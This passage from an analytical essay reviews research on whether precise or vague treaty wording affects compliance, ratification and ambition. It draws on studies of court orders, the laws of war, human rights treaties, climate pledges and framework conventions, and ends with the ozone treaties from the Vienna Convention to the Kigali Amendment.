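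Another possible explanation is that judges write vaguely when they expect defiance and want to hide it. Staton and Romero reply that a court worried mainly about embarrassment would make all its orders vague, whereas this court often gives clear orders that states ignore.

 

Staton and Romero call their findings prima facie evidence and advise scepticism about cause and effect. In their reply, they also allow that a court that cares moderately about its reputation might be vaguest where it expects the most resistance.

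### Retaliation between enemies at war

The laws of war offer a different kind of test because the parties must enforce the rules on each other while fighting. The political scientist James Morrow studied wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) reports that states tend to answer violations with violations, more strongly when both sides have ratified the relevant treaty. The results on clarity come from a later book draft.

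For that draft, Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, rated how each side in every pair of enemies treated the other on issues such as prisoners, civilians and chemical weapons. Clarity here means how clearly an enemy's acts broke the law, from disputed to definite violations, which is a narrower meaning than in the other two studies. The outcome is how strongly the other side responded in kind. The study therefore tests one step in the argument for precision, that states punish a breach more readily when it is unmistakable. It doesn't compare obedience to precise and vague texts.

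The next table comes from the draft's statistical chapter, in which Morrow analysed 1,066 cases. The table covers violations that governments ordered or approved. A higher number means that one side's violations rose more steeply with the other's. The units have no everyday meaning, so only comparisons between the numbers matter.

| How clearly the enemy broke the law | At least one side had not ratified | Both sides had ratified |
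|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| Probably | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Definitely | 0.47 | 0.77 |

When at least one side had not ratified the treaty, the two sides responded about four times as strongly to a definite violation as to a disputed one. When both had ratified, they responded strongly to either kind, possibly because each side already knew from the shared treaty what to expect and so needed less proof before retaliating. But there were only ten disputed cases between states that had both ratified, and both sides behaved fairly well in all of them. That is too few cases to show whether clarity matters between ratifiers, and Morrow rightly puts little weight on the apparent decline from 0.96 to 0.77.

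The result for the other pairs is not secure either. Each side's conduct affects the other's, which makes retaliation look stronger than it is. When Morrow repeated the analysis with a method that corrects for this, clarity no longer strengthened the response. The draft also describes the finding inconsistently, saying in one place that clarity has little real effect and in another that states respond more strongly to clear violations. The ratings cover each side's behaviour over a whole war, so they can't show who responded to whom, or when.

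Differences between issues were larger than any effect of clarity. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians. Morrow attributes this to who can break each rule. Soldiers can't use chemical weapons unless their commanders supply them, but any armed soldier can kill a civilian. No treaty on aerial bombing was in force, only drafts, yet states came closer to the standard in those drafts than to the rules on prisoners of war, which several treaties cover.

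Clear rules may still matter in ways that these ratings miss. In *Order within Anarchy*, the book that grew out of the draft, Morrow presents case studies of prisoners in the two world wars and lists a lack of clarity about what restraint means among the causes of difficulty. Posner, in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, agrees that unclear rules can make cooperation break down, but adds that rules are hard to make precise in advance.

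### From agencies and court orders to technology limits

A limit on a valuable technology would be much more demanding for governments than most of the duties in these studies. Linos and Pegram argue that their case was a hard one, because the Paris Principles were not binding and no state could retaliate by weakening its own human rights agency. They therefore expect firm wording to have effects at least as large in other fields. That is plausible as far as enforcement goes. But the Principles called for governments to put certain powers into a law, which is a far smaller sacrifice than giving up a military or commercial advantage. Anyone can also read the law to see whether they did. Firm wording may improve compliance much less when a limit requires a large sacrifice and is easy to break in secret.

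The court orders are a better guide to how states treat burdensome duties, and they give less reason for optimism. Compliance was much better with clearly worded orders, but states still ignored most of them, including many that threatened their own security forces. A government that sees a technology as vital to its security could well ignore a precise limit on it too.

Linos and Pegram acknowledge that their finding that vague wording does no better than silence may also generalise less well than their finding about firm wording. Governments had almost no part in drafting the Paris Principles, and they might take a vague duty more seriously if they had spent years negotiating it. But any agreement that mixes firm and vague items should give states an incentive to concentrate on the firm ones. Linos and Pegram give the example of an arms treaty, where they would expect a state with many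 hostile neighbours to carry out the firm provisions and perhaps disarm less in other ways. A technology treaty with an exact limit on one activity and a loose duty of care over another would create the same incentive.

Morrow's comparison of issues suggests that the number of people who can break a limit also matters. If an activity needs equipment that only a few organisations have, a government can control it much as commanders control chemical weapons, and other states can reasonably hold the government responsible for a breach. If thousands of people can carry out the activity, violations will occur even when the government acts in good faith, and precise wording won't help other states determine whether the government ordered them.

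Finally, the argument for leaving some things vague is stronger when the technology is new. The Inter-American Court was vaguest about tasks it didn't know how to carry out, and negotiators may know even less about which safeguards will work on a system that nobody has built yet. An exact rule might then get states to comply with the wrong measure. That is a reason to be careful about prescribing methods, but a much weaker reason to be vague about reporting dates or who must let inspectors in, which negotiators can specify without knowing how the technology will develop.

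## Data on what precision costs in membership and ambition

Exact wording can improve compliance and still weaken a treaty if it keeps states out or leads them to promise less. When every member has to accept the same text, a state that dislikes an exact duty can stay out. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government writes its own climate pledge, so almost any state can easily join. Exact wording is then more likely to make governments pledge less than to keep them out.

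### Membership

Mulesky, Sandholtz and Zvobgo (2024), in *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter for Ratification?*, compared the ten core global human rights treaties. Coders read each provision and counted a duty as demanding if it was strong and precise and required domestic action. For example, the invented clause "states shall not execute anyone under 18" would count as demanding. Two other invented clauses would not count: "states shall take suitable steps against discrimination" is strong but imprecise, and "states may consider raising the minimum age for execution to 18" is precise but weak.

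States were less likely to ratify treaties with more demanding duties. An earlier paper, *Do Human Rights Treaty Obligations Matter?* (Mulesky and Sandholtz, 2019), found that fifteen additional demanding duties reduced the likelihood of ratification by nearly 20 per cent, about as much as a move from democracy to autocracy.

That figure comes from event history analysis, which estimates how likely a state that hasn't yet ratified is to do so in a given period. Some of the lost membership is therefore only delayed. Suppose a state has a 10 per cent chance of ratifying each year, and extra duties lower this to 8 per cent. After ten years, 65 per cent of such states will have joined the treaty without the extra duties, and 57 per cent the treaty with them. After thirty years, the figures are 96 and 92 per cent.

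We can't tell from this how much of the effect is due to precision, because the measure combines precision with strength. States might dislike exact wording, or they might dislike being firmly required to do a lot. The analysis also covers only ten treaties, so one unpopular treaty with many duties could change the result considerably, even with controls for other differences between them.

Many treaties also let states join with reservations, which exempt them from particular provisions. Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) found in *Reserving Rights* that states use these exemptions more often against demanding provisions. But states made reservations in little more than 1 per cent of the cases where they could have, so these add only a little to the loss of membership and ambition.

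Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied a much larger set of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. They counted how many states had ratified each by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open. They coded a treaty's obligations as specific if it set numerical targets. They also tried finer scales but couldn't apply them reliably to such different treaties.

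| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications | Statistically distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical targets | 30% fewer | Yes |
| Monitoring | 6% more | No |
| Enforcement | 6% more | No |
| Dispute settlement | 29% more | Yes |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more | Yes |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more | Yes |
| Its own secretariat | 34% fewer | Yes |

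Bernauer and colleagues conclude that there is little support for a general trade-off between depth and participation, and that negotiators needn't always water down a treaty to attract members. That is a fair reading of the whole table, but the result for numerical targets, the feature closest to precision, is less reassuring. Treaties with such targets had fewer members, though the estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 to 49 per cent fewer. Numerical targets also tend to require more of states than general duties do, so again the result doesn't separate the effect of precision from the effect of how much the treaty demands.

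A loss of 30 per cent is much smaller than the loss in the earlier invented example, where precise wording cut membership from nine states to four. If a vague treaty attracts 100 states and a quantified one attracts 70, the quantified treaty achieves more in total if its members do at least 43 per cent more on average. This assumes that the 30 missing states matter no more than the rest, and a count of ratifications doesn't measure that.

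The enforcement result does not show that states are indifferent to penalties. Bernauer and colleagues accept that many enforcement clauses may exist only on paper, which would give governments no reason to fear them. Their data also leave out failed negotiations, and negotiators may have softened some texts in advance to attract more members, so they think they probably underestimate how much specific duties deter states.

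Assistance may make exact duties easier to accept. The Montreal Protocol combined numerical limits, monitoring and enforcement with a fund for developing countries, and 164 states had ratified it by 2006. The Convention on the High Seas, which had none of these, had 59 members. But the 648 per cent figure is too large to be the effect of money alone. As Bernauer and colleagues point out, negotiators are more likely to offer assistance when a problem requires both rich and poor countries to join, and such treaties would tend to have many members even without it.

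In *Agree to Disagree?*, Kassab and Zaki (2020) model when vagueness attracts members. In the model, countries differ in institutional capacity, roughly how well their governments can carry out a policy, and each knows its own capacity better than the others do. Negotiators first settle how precise the treaty will be. Each government then proposes a policy it can defend as consistent with the text, and domestic politics determines whether the country ratifies.

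In the model, countries are more likely to join if many others have joined, especially others of similar capacity. Precision can therefore increase membership when most negotiating countries are capable, or when moderately capable ones join them. If most have weak institutions, or if capacity varies evenly from weak to strong, the treaty needs vaguer wording to attract them. This supports Chayes and Chayes's case for starting with loose wording, but mainly for negotiations that include many countries with weak institutions.

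Kassab and Zaki test this with thin data, covering five treaties on the ozone layer and the climate from 1980 to 2018. They found that states were less likely to ratify the vaguer treaties, and that ratified vague treaties were associated with higher carbon dioxide emissions. But one of the six parts of their precision index is incentives for developing countries, so precise treaties may have gained members because they offered help, as the results of Bernauer and colleagues would suggest. The link with emissions is also hard to interpret, because two of the five treaties were about the ozone layer and were not designed to limit carbon dioxide.

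Researchers can measure wording separately from money or enforcement by counting vague words. One measure uses a list of 54 words, such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "necessary", and calculates the share of a treaty's sentences that contain at least one of them. Across the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, the average share is 9.3 per cent. The main analysis shows no clear relationship between vagueness and the number of founding states, although treaties with more founders should be vaguer if negotiators used vague words to win members. Founding treaties are vaguer when exactly one major power takes part and when states give more authority to a permanent secretariat. These are only correlations, and with so few organisations the analysis could easily miss a modest effect of the number of founders.

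Counting words also gives some odd results. The declaration that founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations contains no vague sentences on this measure, but it is a short text that requires little of its members. The Helsinki Final Act has the highest share of vague sentences, at 23.4 per cent, although Abbott and colleagues used it as an example of a precise agreement. Findings about "precision" can therefore depend heavily on whether a researcher counts words, looks for numbers or judges what the text requires.

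### Ambition in the Paris pledges

Governments differ a lot in how they word their climate pledges. In the first round under the Paris Agreement, 32 pledges set an absolute target for limiting or cutting emissions, 78 promised a cut relative to what emissions would otherwise have been, and 9 set a target relative to the size of the economy. Another 35 only listed policies and actions. An outsider can fairly easily work out what an absolute target means for the climate, but the effect of the other kinds depends on assumptions about economic growth and other trends.

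Tørstad and Wiborg (2024), in *Commitment ambiguity and ambition in climate pledges*, distinguish two sources of this ambiguity. Ambiguity is structural when a government lacks the information to know how much it can cut, and strategic when the government is deliberately unclear. For example, a government that thinks a 10 per cent cut is realistic might promise "10 to 20 per cent, depending on foreign aid" to look more ambitious and be harder to hold to account.

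The two should have different effects. In the model, a government compares its eventual cut with its pledge and dislikes missing in either direction. If it expects voters or other states to punish a shortfall, it will mind falling short more than exceeding the pledge by the same amount, and uncertainty will then make it cautious.

Suppose a government expects to cut emissions by 20 per cent. If it is certain of this, it pledges 20 per cent. Suppose instead that any cut between 10 and 30 per cent is equally likely, that the government's loss from missing its pledge grows with the square of the gap, and that the loss from a shortfall is nine times the loss from an equal surplus. The best pledge is then 15 per cent. If the range narrows to between 15 and 25 per cent, the best pledge rises to 17.5 per cent. A government that cares more about looking ambitious than about falling short raises its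 pledge as its uncertainty grows.

If governments are vague on purpose, their vague pledges should look more ambitious than precise ones, because they want to suggest larger cuts than they expect to make. If vague pledges are less ambitious, the better explanation within the model is that governments are honestly uncertain and cautious.

In the working paper that preceded the article, Tørstad and Wiborg (2023) tested this by scoring the pledges on 20 features, such as the gases they covered, the type of target they set and whether they depended on foreign aid. They combined the scores in three ways: with equal weights, with weights based on how well each feature predicted the type of target, and with a statistical method for finding a common pattern. They measured ambition using existing estimates of how much the world would warm if every country matched a given pledge's level of effort.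 These ranged from 1.2°C for the most ambitious pledges to more than 5.1°C for the least.

Tørstad and Wiborg found that vague pledges were less ambitious on average, although the relationship is weak. In the working paper's figures for 148 countries, all three versions of the ambiguity index show this pattern, but only the equally weighted version's result is significant at the 5 per cent level. On that version, each extra point of ambiguity went with about 0.07°C more implied warming. None of the three overall results was significant when the researchers used an automatic procedure to select the control variables.

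The difference between democracies and autocracies is clearer, and it was significant with all three indexes. Ambiguity went with lower ambition mainly among democracies, while among the least democratic states vague pledges were, if anything, slightly more ambitious. Tørstad and Wiborg explain this by the consequences that democratic governments face at home for missing a target. Opponents and journalists can criticise them, and courts can sometimes force them to act. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the government had to cut emissions by 25 per cent by 2020.

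The data fit the theory but, as Tørstad and Wiborg acknowledge, can't distinguish honest uncertainty from deliberate vagueness. A government that doesn't want to cut emissions might also write a weak, vague pledge to hide how little it promises. That would produce the same correlation even if the government weren't worried about complying. The analysis controls for wealth, fossil fuel income, vulnerability to climate change and government type, but reluctance to cut emissions is hard to measure.

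### What voters prefer

The explanation works only if people in democracies care whether governments keep their pledges. Tørstad and Wiborg tested this in the working paper with a survey experiment on 766 people in Germany, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant twice chose between two imaginary climate agreements. The agreements varied at random in whether the participant's country took part, the cuts required by 2030 (20 or 40 per cent) and the chance of reaching the target (20 or 50 per cent).

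Raising the chance of success from 20 to 50 per cent made people about 25 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement. Doubling the required cut made them only about 6 points more likely to do so.

Some of this gap would appear even if people cared only about emissions. If a failed agreement achieves nothing, doubling the target doubles the expected cut, but raising the chance of success from 20 to 50 per cent multiplies it by two and a half. The observed gap is much bigger than that, so people probably put extra weight on whether the target would be met. But people who prefer an agreement that is likely to succeed may not vote against a government that misses its target. The sample was also not representative, and none of the choices varied how vaguely the agreement was worded.

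### Higher compliance with a weaker result

Governments that are unsure what they can deliver may keep their pledges more often because they promise less. In the example above, the uncertain government has a 50 per cent chance of meeting a pledge to cut emissions by 20 per cent and a 75 per cent chance of meeting a pledge to cut them by 15 per cent. Making the lower pledge improves its record without reducing emissions any further.

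The next table uses invented figures for two groups of ten countries.

| | Precise pledges | Vague pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Average cut pledged | 30% | 15% |
| Countries that meet their pledge | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Average cut by those that miss | 20% | 10% |
| Average cut by the whole group | 26% | 14% |

The vague group complies at a higher rate, but the precise group cuts emissions by nearly twice as much. Downs and colleagues made this objection to high compliance rates in general, and it also applies to pledges that governments write for themselves.

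Researchers don't yet know whether vague Paris pledges are kept more often than precise ones. Tørstad and Wiborg infer the vague pledges' prospects from their lower ambition, and say that researchers should test compliance directly once there are data on implementation. The model doesn't guarantee that vague pledges are kept more often either, because caution offsets only some of the uncertainty, while a government that knew exactly how much it could cut would pledge that amount and always deliver it.

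There is better evidence that ambitious pledges are harder to keep. In *The Ambition Trap*, Tørstad, Hovi and colleagues (2025) found that countries with more ambitious pledges were less likely to implement them. They worry that governments under pressure to promise more will keep raising targets that they can't or won't meet, and that repeated failures will make climate cooperation less credible. In their survey experiment in five major democracies, people cared far more about implementation than about stringency. This may well be the same experiment as in the earlier working paper, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

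NewClimate Institute's *Sequencing climate change mitigation targets and policies* reports that governments in almost a quarter of the countries it covers raised their targets without first adopting enough policies. Several still lacked the policies to meet their original pledges more than seven years after making them. A more precise target would make the gap between targets and policies easier to see, but wouldn't give a government the means to close it.

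If a pledge is vague because the government lacks good emissions data or people who can model its economy, other states can help it write a better one, though this may take time. *Delays in nationally determined contributions often reflect credibility efforts* (2026) attributes many late climate pledges to governments' attempts to make them credible and fit them to domestic policy. If a government is being vague on purpose, technical help is unlikely to change the wording, because it already knows what it is leaving out.

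## Data on whether weak treaties grow stronger

A vague treaty does less harm if governments soon replace it with a strict one, so it matters how often they do. The ozone treaties are the usual example, but people cite them because they worked, and could still cite them if nineteen out of twenty framework conventions had led to nothing. It would be more useful to know what share of all weakly worded treaties, including forgotten ones, later acquired strong rules.

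Several of the studies discussed here suggest that weak treaties often grow stronger but can't be relied on to do so. None of the studies counts how many framework conventions gained protocols that entered into force, but these measure something close to it.

### The case for starting small

Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, argue that international rules rarely begin fully formed, for four reasons. Governments need time to agree that a problem exists. They may also want to try a rule before making it binding. For example, voluntary codes in the late 1980s made exports of dangerous chemicals subject to the importing country's consent, and the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 turned this procedure into law. Rules also have to change as scientific knowledge changes. Finally, states come to trust an institution only after watching it work.

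Their best example of trust is the European Court of Human Rights. After adopting the founding treaty in 1950, governments took eight years to set up the court. It decided its first case in 1960 and found its first violation in 1968. By 1970 it had issued only nine judgments, and many states still refused to accept its authority. By 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 judgments a year.

Treaties can also become more precise without a protocol. The Ramsar Convention requires its members to promote the "wise use" of wetlands, a vague term that the members have since defined in a series of decisions.

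Bodansky and Diringer picked these examples to illustrate growth, so the examples show that it is possible but not how often it happens. They write that growth isn't inevitable and that institutions sometimes go backwards, as the European Economic Community did in 1966 when its members limited majority voting. They think gradual growth was the most promising route politically after the Copenhagen summit of 2009 failed to produce a binding treaty, but they don't claim it is the best way to deal with climate change.

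According to The Environmental Forum's *Getting to Results* (2014), several reviews examined whether environmental accords had protected species or reduced pollution. The reviewers, including the US General Accounting Office, ended up with fundamental doubts about how governments had made such treaties since 1972.

Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, explains that because joining a treaty is voluntary, negotiators tend to settle for terms that the least willing government will accept. Defenders of this approach expect the commitments to grow stronger over time. Young thinks this happened with ozone and, to a lesser extent, with European air pollution, but sees no reason to expect it everywhere. In 2011 the climate treaties seemed to have stalled. Young says researchers still need to find out under what conditions weak treaties grow stronger.

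Young also reports results from two data sets on environmental regimes, meaning treaties together with the institutions around them. In the first, of 37 cases, half of the regimes changed behaviour and 35 per cent played a significant part in solving the problem. In the second, of 172 cases, regimes had a significant or very strong influence in 52 per cent of the cases where the problem had improved. The 52 per cent figure leaves out problems that didn't improve, so it doesn't measure how often regimes succeed. None of these figures separates regimes that began weak from those that began strong.

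### Soft starts compared with strict clubs

Downs's data on the 21 environmental agreements mentioned earlier bear more directly on the question. The agreements come from a set of 50 in force that the United States had signed. Fourteen had all the features that transformationalists recommend, such as soft initial obligations and near-unanimous voting. The other seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted more states later.

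Nearly a third of the fourteen soft starts, presumably four, appear to have achieved nothing, which leaves about ten that led to some change in behaviour. That is a better record than critics of loose treaties might expect, but the count probably overstates the treaties' effect, because Downs's measure of depth can include changes that would have happened anyway.

The median strict club scored 53 per cent higher for depth than the median soft start, on a scale that Downs describes as relatively crude. The difference remained after he controlled for size, since a small group can usually agree on more than a large one. The clubs' membership also grew by 308 per cent on average. Downs takes this as evidence against the transformationalist fear that states will refuse to join a strict agreement they had no part in writing.

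The membership figure is less impressive than it sounds, because percentage growth favours treaties that start small. A treaty that grows from 5 members to 20 has grown by 300 per cent, while one that starts with 150 can't double. The group also contained only seven agreements, so one that grew a lot could have raised the average considerably. Downs put agreements in this group partly because they had admitted members in stages, so some of the growth may be built into the definition. A small, strict agreement that never attracted new members might not have been included.

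The weakness of the depth result is that the seven clubs differed from the soft starts in several ways at once. The states that formed the clubs may have been keener to act, in which case they might have done nearly as much under a loose treaty. The comparison still counts against the view that soft beginnings are the dependable route to strong rules, because if that were true, the soft starts should have caught up.

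Downs adds that enforcement tends to strengthen as cooperation deepens. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which ended in 1994, governments removed many trade barriers and also took away the losing side's power to block a ruling against it. Downs believes there would have been no deal without this change. European governments likewise strengthened their common court when they agreed to closer union in the Maastricht Treaty. He knows of no data set that would test this pattern systematically. But if the pattern is general, a treaty designed to avoid penalties will at some point have to change its design to deepen cooperation.

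### What followed from ambitious goals

In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?* (2025), Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer studied whether an ambitious goal with no legal force changes what governments do. They started with 696 environmental agreements on 73 issues, of which 371 contained a challenging objective. They dropped 145 of those 371 because the objective was not specific enough, 22 because it was not ambitious enough, and 111 because the treaty also set binding technical targets for the same purpose. That left 93 treaties on 18 issues. They then set aside small local problems, which left eight issues to study.

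For each one, they first checked whether governments had made costly policy changes toward the goal. If so, they used case histories to judge whether the goal could have been a reason for those changes.

| Issue and date of the goal | What the goal was | Costly policy change afterwards? | Could the goal have contributed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, 1985 | Protect people and nature from damage to the ozone layer | Yes | Possibly |
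| Acid rain, 1979 | Limit air pollution and reduce it "as far as possible" | Yes | Marginally |
| Pollution from ships, 1973 | End intentional pollution of the sea by oil and other substances | Yes | Unlikely |
| Climate before the Paris Agreement, 1992 and 2009 | Prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, later put as a limit of 2°C | No | – |
| Sea fisheries, 1958 and 1995 | Conserve fish stocks | No | – |
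| Desertification, 1994 | Combat desertification and reduce the effects of drought | No | – |
| Plant pests, 1951 | Prevent pests from spreading | No | – |
| Haze in South-East Asia, 2002 | Prevent and monitor smoke from land and forest fires | No | – |

The unsuccessful treaties often developed very slowly. Members signed the plant treaty in 1951 but had no international standards under it until 1993. In 2010, more than 100 members had not begun the reporting they had promised. Indonesia, the most important country for the haze agreement, did not ratify it until 2014. The agreement's coordinating centre opened in 2023, 21 years after the signing.

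In the shipping case, governments did act, but mainly for reasons other than the goal. In 1977 President Carter threatened to require separate ballast tanks on every tanker entering an American port, whatever other countries did. The negotiators who then agreed on the tanks talked almost entirely about technical requirements and hardly mentioned the goal.

Benveniste and colleagues considered six ways a goal might work. It might tell governments what others intend to do, spread expert knowledge, or make a policy seem legitimate. It might also guide cities and companies directly, help campaigners press a reluctant government, or encourage already willing countries to go further. They found possible signs of only the last two, and only after a large coalition had formed. In the ozone case, British campaigners may have used the goal to press their government, but new scientific findings arrived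 at about the same time and could explain the change on their own. In the abstract of a later Stanford University talk, *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste adds that wealth, the cost of cutting pollution, domestic support and relative power explained more of the policy change than the goals did.

Governments thus made costly changes on three of the eight issues. This is a very rough base rate, because with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 75 per cent. The cases are also not a random sample of weak treaties. Benveniste and colleagues suggest that governments set binding targets where they agree strongly and write vague statements where they hardly agree at all, and their eight issues fall in between. They dropped the 145 vaguest agreements and don't report what happened to them.

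The finding can be reconciled with Linos and Pegram's study, where firm wording in a non-binding text roughly tripled the odds that a human rights agency had a given feature, because that text asked for specific tasks. A government told that its agency needs a basis in law knows what to do and can do it alone. A limit of 2°C specifies a temperature but not what each government must do. No country can meet it alone, and if the world misses it, nobody can say which country broke its promise.

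Most of the eight goals aren't very precise even about the outcome. Benveniste and colleagues count them as specific, but a government could claim to be combating desertification while doing almost anything. Linos and Pegram found no detectable effect from vague wording, so the two studies largely agree. They would conflict only over a different kind of text, such as a non-binding agreement that named the power stations each country should close and the dates.

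### Which treaties keep changing their rules

*Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) records when the members of 371 environmental agreements added a protocol, an amendment or another formal supplement. The frequency of these changes varies widely. The members of the 1979 convention on migratory species first changed it after six years and then changed it ten more times. The members of the 1977 treaty against using environmental modification as a weapon have never changed it, although the techniques have developed a good deal since then.

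Laurens and colleagues argue that governments revise a treaty when they learn something they didn't know during the negotiations. They found that treaties changed more often when they had well-developed institutions, where members meet and exchange information, and when their drafters had planned for later change. Treaties also changed more when fewer original signatories had ratified than expected, and when many new states had joined.

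The result for low ratification shows why counting changes to a treaty does not measure whether its rules grew stronger. Members may revise a treaty to win over states that stayed out, for example by softening it or offering money. China and India at first refused to ratify the Montreal Protocol because it gave developing countries no financial or technical help, and members changed it in 1990 partly for that reason.

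*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* reports on a random sample of 183 amendments to environmental treaties. About 60 per cent clearly strengthened environmental protection or the institutions behind it, another 30 per cent probably did, and only about 2 per cent seemed to weaken protection. So when governments do amend an environmental treaty, they nearly always strengthen it, although adding one species to a protected list counts as much in these figures as banning an industrial chemical.

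The same paper tries to explain why members amend some treaties and not others. An amendment procedure makes change possible but doesn't give anyone a reason to want it. Trade restrictions might provide that reason. If a treaty limits trade in a polluting product, companies that make a cleaner substitute gain customers and can then lobby for stricter limits. Restrictions can also hurt companies in countries that haven't joined. When members of the Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of fish caught by ships from non-member countries, the shipowners put pressure on their governments, and countries such as Belize and Honduras joined.

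Across 647 treaties, each additional type of trade restriction was associated with about 23 per cent more amendments and 15 per cent more states joining later, after controlling for each treaty's age and length. The link with amendments appeared only in treaties that had an amendment procedure, which fits the idea that changing a treaty requires both a procedure and somebody who wants the change. However, the analysis can't fully rule out that governments that care a lot about a problem are more likely both to restrict trade at the start and to strengthen the treaty later.

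Some other results complicate simple advice about treaty design. Treaties with compliance or enforcement mechanisms did not clearly have more amendments than those without, although Downs found that enforcement and depth went together. Amendments and depth are different measures, since a strict treaty may change behaviour a great deal without needing any amendment. Treaties with a fund attracted more new members but, if anything, had fewer amendments. Amendments also varied by subject, and the 28 energy treaties and 5 security treaties had hardly any. Five treaties are too few to show that security agreements in general are rarely amended, but these results give no reason to think that they grow as easily as pollution treaties.

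This analysis treats each protocol as a separate treaty, so it doesn't measure how protocols strengthen framework conventions. A convention that has gained several strict protocols but never changed its own text counts as static. Laurens and colleagues include protocols, but combine them with amendments and other additions.

### What a count of framework conventions would need

The databases that these researchers used already contain the texts and dates of several hundred treaties, so a count looks feasible. Deciding which treaties to include is harder, because the term "framework convention" has no fixed meaning and researchers who rely on the label may mostly find the well-known ones. Researchers would have to classify each treaty by its original text, without looking at what came later, and include conventions that never entered into force.

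The answer would then depend heavily on what counts as success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 40 framework conventions.

| Test of success | Conventions that pass | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The members adopted at least one protocol | 24 | 60% |
| At least one protocol entered into force | 18 | 45% |
| A protocol in force sets specific duties | 10 | 25% |
| The countries causing most of the problem have also ratified it | 6 | 15% |

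Supporters of framework conventions could accurately cite the first line, and critics the last. The last line is the most relevant to whether the problem gets smaller, but it also takes the most work to establish, because someone has to read every protocol and find out how much each member contributes to the problem.

A convention signed two years ago hasn't failed just because it has no protocol yet. To allow for this, researchers could compare all conventions at the same age, such as 10 and 20 years after signature, or use event history analysis, as Laurens and colleagues did. How long each protocol took is also worth reporting, since one that arrives after 30 years may be too late to help.

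The count should also record treaties that were strengthened without a protocol. The Ramsar members made "wise use" more precise through decisions, and European judges did much the same for human rights through their rulings.

Even a good count of the vague treaties that grew stronger wouldn't show that starting with one was the right choice. Governments choose framework conventions when they can't agree on more, so a low success rate might only reflect how hard those problems were, and a high one might mean that governments would soon have accepted strict rules anyway. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare problems handled through framework conventions with similar ones where governments held out for a strict treaty or where a few went ahead alone. Downs attempted the second comparison with 21 agreements, and a larger version could use the treaties that researchers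 have catalogued since.

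## Ozone from the Vienna Convention to the Kigali Amendment

The ozone treaties are the best-known case of a vague convention followed by strict rules, and the strict rules worked. But the case supports starting with vague wording only if the Vienna Convention helped to produce the Montreal Protocol, or at least made it happen sooner, rather than just preceding it.

### What governments agreed in 1985

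In the early 1970s scientists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments adopted a joint research plan in 1977 and began negotiating a treaty in 1981, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

By 1985 two groups of states were proposing different limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had already restricted CFCs in spray cans and wanted other states to do the same. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity. Each proposal would have required little change from its sponsors and much more from the other side. The negotiators dropped both and adopted the Vienna Convention without any limits.

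The convention requires parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm from "human activities which modify or are likely to modify the ozone layer", but the clause doesn't name the activities. CFCs appear only in an annex on research, in a list of chemicals that might affect ozone.

The treaty was vague, but the same conference passed a separate, non-binding resolution with a fairly precise plan for the next one. It asked the UN Environment Programme to organise workshops on CFCs and then call a conference to adopt a protocol, if possible in 1987.

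### The limits from 1987 to 2016

Governments met the date, and adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They tightened it twice in the next five years.

| Meeting | Limits on the original CFCs in developed countries, relative to 1986 | What else members agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from July 1989, 20% cut from July 1993, 50% cut from July 1998 | A later freeze on halons, which are used to fight fires |
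| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, none from 2000 | Limits on ten more CFCs and two solvents; a fund for developing countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, none from 1996 | Limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide, and on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first substitutes for CFCs; a non-compliance procedure |

Under the original schedule, a developed country that used 100,000 tons of CFCs in 1986 could have used about 1.4 million tons between July 1989 and the end of 2009. The London schedule reduced that to about 0.7 million tons, and the Copenhagen schedule to about 0.5 million. Within five years, members had cut the original allowance by nearly two-thirds.

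The Kigali Amendment of 2016 dealt with a side effect of this success. Manufacturers had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing from the treaties' administrative office, sets out the targets. Most developed countries had to start cutting HFC production and consumption in 2019 and must reach an 85 per cent cut by 2036. Most developing countries came under limits in 2024 and must reach an 80 per cent cut by 2045. A smaller group of developing countries, including India and the Gulf states, comes under limits in 2028 and must reach an 85 per cent cut by 2047. Each group's cuts are measured against its own baseline.

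The talks took seven years and ended after an all-night session. By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment. The Ozone Secretariat reports that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. These first targets were easy, however, since many developing countries have so far only had to stop increasing their HFC use.

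### How members were able to keep tightening

Adjustments bind every member without new ratification, so they can take effect sooner than amendments. At London, the faster schedule for the original CFCs was an adjustment and took effect in March 1991, while the limits on new chemicals needed an amendment, which entered into force only in August 1992. Members have used adjustments several times since. In 2007, for example, they brought forward the end date for HCFCs in developing countries from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment.

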